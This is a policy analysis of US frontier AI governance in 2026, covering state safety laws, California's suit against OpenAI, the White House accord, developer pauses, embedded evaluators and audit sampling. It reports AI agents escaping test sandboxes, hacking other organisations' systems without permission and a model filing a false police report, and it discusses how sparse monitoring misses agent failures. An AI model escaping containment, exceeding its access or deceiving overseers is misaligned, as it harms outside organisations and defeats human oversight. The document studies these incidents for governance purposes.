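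A $1 million fine is probably enough to make a company take inexpensive steps, such as publishing a document or filing a report on time, but it won't persuade a frontier developer to delay a valuable model. The law could still have some effect on such decisions, because a ruling that a company had ignored its own safety rules would matter to customers, investors and other potential plaintiffs.

### New York and Illinois

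New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required annual independent audits and set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended law, which she signed on 27 March 2026, has no release ban, audit requirement or special protection for whistleblowers, and it lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

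The amendments also added some rules that California lacks. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without registering and paying a fee towards the regulator's costs. The regulator is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. It can write further rules, including "additional reporting or publication requirements", according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This power may be the most important part of the Act, since the office could tighten the requirements without another vote. But Bullock thinks practical and constitutional limits may keep a New York financial agency from regulating California software companies very closely.

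Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first US law to require outside audits of frontier developers. The table draws mainly on a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
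|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Specific whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
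| Can stop a dangerous release | No | No | No |

The Illinois auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. These rules address part of Karpf's objection to evaluators who depend on the companies they examine, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to set standards for auditors.

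The audit also covers only whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which mostly means following its own framework. Certification in the chemical industry had much the same limitation and brought no measurable improvement.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The most important enforcement case so far relies mainly on older laws. On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes on its title page: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and part of the state's public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

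The suit's title page does not list SB 53, and early news reports of the suit do not mention it. The suit could still rely on SB 53, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But the break-in fits SB 53 poorly. Because it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, it would be a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The older laws also let a court order changes in how a company works, whereas the enforcement section of SB 53 provides only for fines.

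The state mainly claims that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control when it did not. According to the complaint, the company deliberately removes safeguards from models during experiments, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and broke its internal policies. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

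OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with the attorney general. Other developers have had similar incidents, but this doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

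The state wants a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. It also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Penalties for 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53, but counting one violation for each of a million misled users would bring the total to $2.5 billion.

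A court order could matter more than the money. The state is asking the court to make OpenAI remove the danger to the public and stop the alleged practices, which concern how the company tests and trains models before release. Such an order could limit development directly, which none of the three state AI laws does. But the judge would have to decide what adequate containment means, because no statute sets a technical standard for it. The case had barely begun by early December.

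A few days before the state sued, four non-profits filed a similar suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies can't reliably control their models and "must be stopped". One example it gives is an Anthropic model that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups sued under the Unfair Competition Law, as only the attorney general can sue for fines under SB 53. Four of the five companies were already defending the antitrust suit filed in September, which accuses them of agreeing to slow down.

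The best-known accusation under SB 53 is the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the accusation in September. If OpenAI's framework required those assessments, the accusation is serious, because SB 53 requires a summary by the day of release. California does not appear to have fined anyone under the law yet.

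### Attempts to override the states

While the states were writing these laws, Republicans in Washington were trying to override them. In the summer of 2025, Congress considered a moratorium that would have displaced all state laws specific to AI and, as Bullock puts it, replaced them with "essentially nothing". That autumn, supporters tried to add an override to the annual defence bill. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties objected, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). They argued that AI poses significant risks, especially to children, and that states need to be free to use existing laws and write new ones.

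President Trump signed an executive order in December to take control of AI regulation away from the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and Cooley advised companies in March that the California and New York laws remained in force until Congress or the courts acted.

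The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois use the same computing threshold, the same revenue threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins expects that a developer that already complies with the first two will need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit. The usual argument for a federal override, that companies can't be expected to follow 50 different sets of rules, is therefore weak for the frontier laws, though it is a reasonable worry about AI laws in general.

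A better argument is that the federal government could regulate AI developers more competently than the states. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would give CAISI, the federal testing centre, $100 million a year, move it out of its current parent agency and make it a regulator. Private organisations licensed by CAISI would regularly assess whether developers were doing enough to reduce catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, so one as thin as xAI's might no longer be enough.

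In return, the draft would override for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Some commentators think this would affect only the three frontier laws. Bullock doubts that a court would read it so narrowly, and nobody can be sure because no earlier federal statute uses the phrase. He considers the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He also objects that, although CAISI could penalise a developer for refusing to hire an auditor, it isn't clear that the developer would have to act on the auditor's findings.

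### Whether an evaluator could block a model

Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals for federal legislation in June 2026. Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the release of a model if outside tests found an unacceptable risk, while the evaluator in OpenAI's blueprint could not block deployment.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic changed its position. It had supported SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, and detailed rules might have created pointless work while missing the real risks. Transparency would produce the evidence for better laws. He argues that Mythos's hacking abilities now provide some of that evidence, and that the government should treat frontier models somewhat like aircraft, which must pass technical tests before anyone can fly in them. Either a public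 agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could do the testing.

The strongest reason to include a power to block releases is that an evaluator without one can only report. A developer could receive an alarming assessment and release the model anyway, as it could have under Biden's executive order. There are also substantial reasons against the power. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need, and a mistaken refusal would keep a useful product from everyone. Officials could also use the power against a company they disliked. Anthropic proposes limiting it to four kinds of risk and adding protection against political favouritism. Two days after Amodei published the proposal, the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market without any such protection.

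Even if Congress enacted the power as proposed, it would have a significant gap because it applies to deployment. The government could not use it to stop a training run or a company's internal use of an unreleased model, though Anthropic does want developers to report serious incidents and secure their weights.

A draft Senate bill in September would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. But on the same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and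 that Trump remained opposed to regulation.

Other senators pursued a more modest measure, under which the FTC would enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

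At about the same time, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, tried to pass a bill to make federal review of frontier models mandatory. He sought unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if no senator objects, but a Republican objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reported that two of Warner's other bills passed, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency. Because the objection prevented a vote on mandatory review, it doesn't show that a majority opposed it. Warner would need floor time from Republican leaders to get an ordinary vote.

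### What the state laws have changed

Only California's law, SB 53, was fully in force in 2026, so any effect on developers' conduct so far comes mostly from that law or from companies preparing for the others. SB 53 passes the first two steps of the test, but passing the second means less than it seems to, because the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry practice, according to the law's text. The law mainly makes it harder for them to stop. A company can still rewrite its framework, but it can no longer withdraw it when competition gets difficult, and a developer that refuses to sign voluntary commitments still has to publish one.

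Changes in developers' practice are mostly hidden from the public. Incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to begin publishing anonymised summaries of incidents until 2027. The public learned that OpenAI had admitted to more than 80 losses of control because the attorney general investigated and sued. A state's general powers to subpoena and sue have therefore produced more public information about loss of control than the reporting system designed for that purpose.

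There is no public evidence that any of the three laws has delayed or stopped a model. The closest case is OpenAI's restriction of Astra in August 2026. SB 53 exposed the company to a fine if it ignored its own framework, which may have added a little pressure to follow it. But OpenAI cited the framework and the break-in as its reasons, not the law, and a possible fine of $1 million was trivial compared with the cost of cutting back work on its most advanced model.

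## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of promises with the signatures on a second page. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. On the same day, a Republican senator blocked Warner's bill on mandatory federal review.

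"Super Intelligence" in the title is the government's new term for artificial intelligence and doesn't refer to AI beyond human ability. Trump signed an order replacing the old term the same day, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The accord therefore concerns the frontier models that companies already build.

### The four layers

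The companies promise "four layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. Internal controls. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
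2. An internal team. The company empowers staff to check that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator, who independently assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

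The promise about hacking follows several incidents at the companies that made it. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

The accord's controls apply during training, a stage that most AI laws barely regulate. It is less clear whether the accord covers a finished model that a company is only testing, as OpenAI was in July, though the promise about hacking would mean little if it didn't.

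The accord contains no rule for resolving disagreements between executives and the internal team, and the team's influence depends on how they are resolved. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A team with direct access to the board could have taken those warnings there.

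The board committee may be the most useful of the four layers because a board can overrule a chief executive and hold back a model. But directors are only as independent as the company's owners allow. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. These meetings could add to their antitrust problem, because a president's signature doesn't exempt the companies from the Sherman Act. A standard that delays releases would carry the most legal risk, and it is also the kind that would constrain development.

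The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and they promise to carry out the steps whether or not a law requires it. The quoted wording doesn't oblige them to support a bill, though a signatory would find it a little awkward to argue later that mandatory audits were unworkable. A law that codified only these steps would still not limit what a company could build.

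### What the text leaves out

The accord sets no capability threshold, so no test result requires a company to stop. It gives nobody outside the company the power to block a release and sets no penalty for breaking a promise. It also doesn't mention the pace of development, even though several company heads had spent much of September calling for a slowdown.

All six companies had already gone further in one respect under the Seoul commitments, where each agreed to stop if it couldn't reduce a model's risks enough. The accord doesn't cancel that promise, but a company can meet all four layers without keeping it. If an auditor found a serious problem, the company could announce that it had fixed the problem and release the model without anyone else's agreement.

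The accord is stronger on outside checks than the Seoul text, which made them optional. The accord's signatories promise an outside assessment and a report to independent directors.

The accord sets no penalty for breaking it, but a signatory that lies about its compliance might be penalized under existing law. California's suit against OpenAI rests largely on the claim that the company misled the public about its safety practices. A state attorney general could make a similar argument if a signatory told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive business practices. These laws are a fairly weak substitute for a penalty in the accord, since a company can protect itself by saying less.

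### Who signed and who did not

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists six signatories, which do not include Microsoft or Amazon. Both companies had signed the 2023 White House pledges and the Seoul commitments, and both develop their own models and rent computing power to other developers. No foreign company signed the accord, so it does not cover Mistral or any Chinese developer.

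SpaceX is probably the most valuable addition. xAI had stayed out of the 2023 pledges, and its safety framework is one of the thinnest that any large developer has published, so it has more to change than OpenAI or Anthropic.

Nvidia's main business is selling the chips on which other companies train models, but its promises cover only the models it trains and deploys itself. Aguirre and others consider the chip supply the best place to enforce a limit on frontier AI, but the accord does not use it this way.

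### The task force and its dates

Trump told reporters at the signing that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and that he would choose someone to oversee the agreement after consulting the industry (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The job went to a task force that the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. One of its vice-chairs, Andrew Ferguson, had suspected as chairman of the FTC that AI companies wanted regulation to keep out competitors, so at least one overseer is unlikely to assume that the companies' motives are good.

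The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. It has 120 days to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other research with both civilian and military uses
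- control of models and accountability for them

If the 120 days began with the charter, they end on about 12 February 2027.

The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the six companies on 3 December. The White House published the results that evening. The table combines Stan's list with the wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

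| Date | What each company is to do | Firm or an aim |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Firm |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Firm |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for internal controls | Firm |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Firm |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Aim |

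"Firm" means only that the companies accepted the date without qualification, since missing it carries no penalty. They say only that they "will aim" for the board review, which is a little surprising because a meeting is easier to arrange than technical standards, though some companies may need to appoint suitable directors first.

The companies have to hire an auditor by the end of December, but Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and receive its first report a year later, by which time it would probably have replaced the audited models.

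The timing is also awkward because the auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards must be in place. They could help by using that month to tell a company that its draft standards are too weak, but an auditor who helps write a standard has less reason to criticise it afterwards.

The statement of 3 December also describes the auditor's job more broadly than the accord does. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. In the statement, the companies agree to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which would seem to require examining the models themselves. An auditor could cite that phrase when asking to examine a model, but a press statement is a poor basis for insisting on it. As of 6 December, none of the dates had arrived.

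### What an outside audit would need

Three of the four layers consist of people who work for the company or sit on its board, so much of the accord's value depends on the auditor. An audit would have to meet roughly these conditions to constrain a developer.

| | What would constrain a developer | What the accord settles |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The auditor judges whether the controls are good enough for what the model can do, including models used only in-house | Partly: the auditor judges whether controls work as intended |
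| Access | The auditor chooses which models, logs and staff to examine | Nothing |
| Independence | The developer can't reward a favourable result or punish a critical one | Only that the auditor is "independent", without a definition |
| Publication | The government gets the full findings and the public gets a summary | Nothing; the findings go to the board committee |
| Consequences | Training or release waits until the developer has fixed a serious problem | Partly: the committee makes sure of a fix, with no deadline and no halt |

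The phrase "as intended" weakens the audit's scope because the company decides what it intends. If a developer sets its monitoring software to read one in every hundred agent transcripts, the software could work exactly as intended and still miss most of what the agents do. Accountants who audit a company's financial controls check both whether the controls are well designed and whether people follow them. An audit that checked only whether people follow the controls would have the same weakness as the chemical industry's certificate.

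An AI auditor would need an outside standard to judge the design against. The "minimum internal standards" due in January could serve as one if all six companies adopted the same text, perhaps at their regular meetings. If each company writes its own, the auditor can only judge each company by that company's own standards.

Auditors' access to runs matters because serious failures may be rare. If an agent breaks out of its restrictions in one run out of a thousand, an auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen runs has about a 10 percent chance of seeing even one case (1 − 0.999^100). Reading 1,000 runs raises the chance to 63 percent, and 3,000 runs to 95 percent. These figures assume that failures are independent and that the auditor recognises one when it appears. They don't apply if the company picks the runs.

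The three researchers who investigated OpenAI's July break-in read transcripts on that scale, but only after the damage was done and at the company's invitation. A routine audit would need similar access before anything goes wrong, which is one argument for embedded evaluators.

The Illinois law is already more specific about auditor independence, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The task force could address this by keeping a list of qualified auditors and assigning them to companies, though few organisations have the skills to qualify.

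Publishing a full audit could be dangerous because it might give attackers a list of weaknesses. But the signatories write that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, which seems unlikely if only directors read the results. INPO's compromise in nuclear power could work here too. The results would be confidential, but inspectors could pass them to a regulator.

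The most serious gap is the lack of consequences. In the two-developer game, a good auditor makes racing more likely to be detected, but without a penalty, a developer that is caught loses nothing. Damage to a company's reputation would be a penalty of sorts, but only if the auditor's findings became public.

An audit without penalties could still help if the developers are in a stag hunt, where each would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. The audit would have to show whether a developer was holding back, and its rivals would have to see the results, but the accord provides for neither.

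### Whether companies should police themselves

Trump sees the accord as proof that AI companies can police themselves. He praised their "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding", while Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), described it as "nonbinding". Earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle" the technology, partly because he thinks the United States is in a winner-take-all race with China. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

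The best argument for this approach is speed. The six companies signed 17 days after Amodei published his call for a slowdown, while Senate talks on a bipartisan bill had stalled. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, was fairly positive about the accord. He told the Associated Press that it is meant to balance regulation with room to innovate, including work on making models safer.

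Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start". He told reporters that the technology has "very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing them was "still under discussion". In June his company had proposed letting the government block dangerous releases, which goes far beyond the accord. He and Sacks could both accept the text because its sentence about future laws is vague enough to suit both. They disagree about whether a company's own responsibility is sufficient or a stopgap until someone outside has authority over it.

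Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing". He pointed to the recent hacking incidents and expects the consequences to grow as the models improve. Alex Pascal, head of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that the public suffers the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. He therefore thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

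The chemical industry's record partly supports Pascal, since its voluntary programme seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. Developers might likewise work hard to keep agents out of their own networks but take less care over risks to outsiders. The July break-in did both kinds of damage, so the two aren't always easy to separate.

Another worry is that the accord favours large companies. Smaller developers had already complained in August that the government's testing framework was private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). They could make much the same complaint about standards that six of the richest companies write in regular meetings. The accord doesn't apply to smaller rivals for now, but its standards could burden them if Congress copied them into law and only companies with large compliance departments could meet them.

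### What has changed since September

The accord passes the first step of the test because the companies signed it. The roadmaps due on 31 December would be the first documents, and the only ones the companies have agreed to announce.

It will be harder to show that the accord changed what companies do because, as Rugaber and colleagues note, they were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. OpenAI's safety framework already gives a board committee oversight of its decisions, and Anthropic had promised outside review of some of its risk reports. Little will have changed if either company names an evaluator it already works with, while an auditor with real access at SpaceX would be a bigger change.

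No delay or halt can yet be attributed to the accord. OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the signing. Altman said on television the next day that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI might have acted with the White House meeting in mind, but the hacking incidents are a simpler explanation.

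Because Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, researchers could compare them with the six signatories to help judge its effect. No such comparison was possible in the nuclear industry. If the signatories give auditors more access during 2027 and those two don't, the accord is probably part of the reason. The comparison is imperfect, since both companies rely more on renting out computing power than most of the signatories do. It may also be short-lived, because from January 2028 the Illinois law will require annual audits of every large frontier developer it covers, whether or not the developer signed the accord.

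## Developers' 2026 pauses and their proposals for common limits

When Sam Altman signed the accord on 29 September, OpenAI had not trained or evaluated its most capable models for nine days. This was the company's second pause in two months. Anthropic announced a delay at the end of November, and both companies published plans for limits on frontier development that month. The pauses pass the fourth step of the test because developers stopped some work, but they fail the fifth because no shared commitment required them to stop.

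### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August, soon after the July break-in, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). Eleven days earlier, the company had restricted work on Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, so the two measures may well overlap. Other training continued. As the Astra restriction had shown, a pause that covers one class of models may slow a developer's overall work very little, because the developer can move the computing power to other models.

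The September pause was wider, covering both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, though not its work on weaker ones. It began on 20 September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to cut it off from other systems, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI resumed on 1 October. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and staff can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

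Those repairs are useful, but OpenAI itself decided when they were good enough to restart. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that the two named no outside verifier. The accord can't have caused the pause, which began nine days before anyone signed it.

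### Anthropic's wait and its delay

Anthropic's measures came with a second essay by its chief executive, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Under one measure, Anthropic's staff won't use a model that "advances the frontier" for research meant to make future models more capable until 14 days after it is trained. They can still use it for safety and security work during that time, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

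Anthropic delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

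Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that block misuse. It is moving more than 100 technical staff, including some of its most senior capability researchers, to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens who had already moved. Parekh notes that Amodei describes all these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

| | What stopped | What continued | Trigger |
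|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | Other training | The July break-in and concern about Astra's hacking abilities |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Work on less capable models | An agent's escape from a training sandbox |
| Anthropic's wait | Capability research with a new frontier model, for 14 days | Safety and security work with that model; capability research with older ones | A precaution against recursive self-improvement |
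| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks | Work outside that training run | A precaution; no incident |

No outside body appears to have publicly confirmed any of the four. This matters a good deal for Anthropic's delay, because outsiders never saw the original schedule. A company could present a training run that was late for other reasons, perhaps a chip shortage, as an act of restraint. That is less likely here because Anthropic moved senior researchers off capability work, which a company that only wanted to look cautious would be unlikely to do.

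Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks earlier, and Parekh reports that they rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what the delay will cost, but the rise makes the delay a less convincing sign that Anthropic would give up money for safety.

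None of the four shared arrangements these companies had joined by then (the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments, the EU code and the accord) required them to stop in these circumstances. OpenAI's August pause came closest to being required, because the safety framework it maintains under the Seoul commitments requires extra safeguards for a model with critical hacking abilities. Anthropic commits in its own policy to a delay in only two narrow situations, and it hasn't claimed that either applied.

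This counts against the view that a developer can't slow down alone. Amodei explains it as a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

In a small example from the same fortnight, OpenAI published a previously confidential measure of its models' progress on 22 November, several commentators urged Anthropic to do likewise, and it did so on 4 December. But a developer gives up less by publishing a chart than by postponing a training run, and no rival appears to have matched the six-week delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also races to build the most capable models so that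 its example will carry weight, and that its rivals then copy its speed as well as its safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate.

### From three steps to five principles

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support because of competition law.
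3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed the September plan within hours, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, dissented, and Washington called the plan a hoax.

The November essay turns the plan into an outline for US legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles:

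- **Risk assessment.** A developer assesses a frontier model when training starts and when internal use starts, as well as at release, and discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed private testers examine the models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer has to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** A developer waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
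- **Pacing.** Capability thresholds block the training or deployment of any model that lacks matching gains in safety and security.

Anthropic's June proposal covered only releases. The largest change in the November version is the power to block training, so that version could have applied to the unreleased research model involved in the July break-in.

Amodei wants the federal law to set minimum requirements that US states can add to, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from negligence lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. He would accept federal law overriding state law on subjects like deepfakes or labelling, but not on frontier safety, and he thinks liability is vital but isn't enough on its own.

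Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he expects great benefits from it. He also thinks developers can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Sceptics doubted his sincerity before this essay. When Anthropic suggested a global slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down" and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The six-week delay is some evidence against that judgement, but it isn't decisive, because Anthropic chose its length and can end it.

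The outline's chances depend on a new Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, as Parekh (2026) notes in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. But a bill would also need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto, and Huang has opposed Amodei all year on China and on models with published weights.

### What an embedded evaluator can see and tell

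Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Under the plan he published in September, they check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and judge the alignment of both the training process and the finished model. Without them, outsiders would have to rely on the company's word that it was keeping a promise to slow down.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would track three measures: how much AI research the models do themselves, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The measure of computing power would have been useful in August because it shows whether work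 that stops on one model resumes on another.

In an early trial in October 2026, METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It had a high level of access and could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

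Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair, since publishing methods for faster AI research would defeat the purpose of pacing. But readers, including rivals deciding whether to hold back, then have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR itself found ambiguous. Giving a public authority the right to see the unredacted version would solve much of this problem, and it is hard to see how a private arrangement could.

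### How much a waiting period would slow development

The effect of a waiting period depends on how long a model generation takes and on how much work stops during the wait. Assuming that all progress stops gives an upper bound. A developer that takes 120 days to produce each generation would then produce 3.0 generations a year without a wait (365 / 120), 2.7 with a 14-day wait (365 / 134), and 1.7 with a 90-day wait (365 / 210).

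The real effect would be smaller, mainly because staff would continue their research with the previous model's help. Suppose the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast as the old one does. In 90 days with the old model, staff would do work that would take 60 days with the new one, so the wait would delay their research by 30 days.

| Length of wait | Generations a year if all progress stops | Generations a year if the old model keeps helping |
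|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 2.4 |

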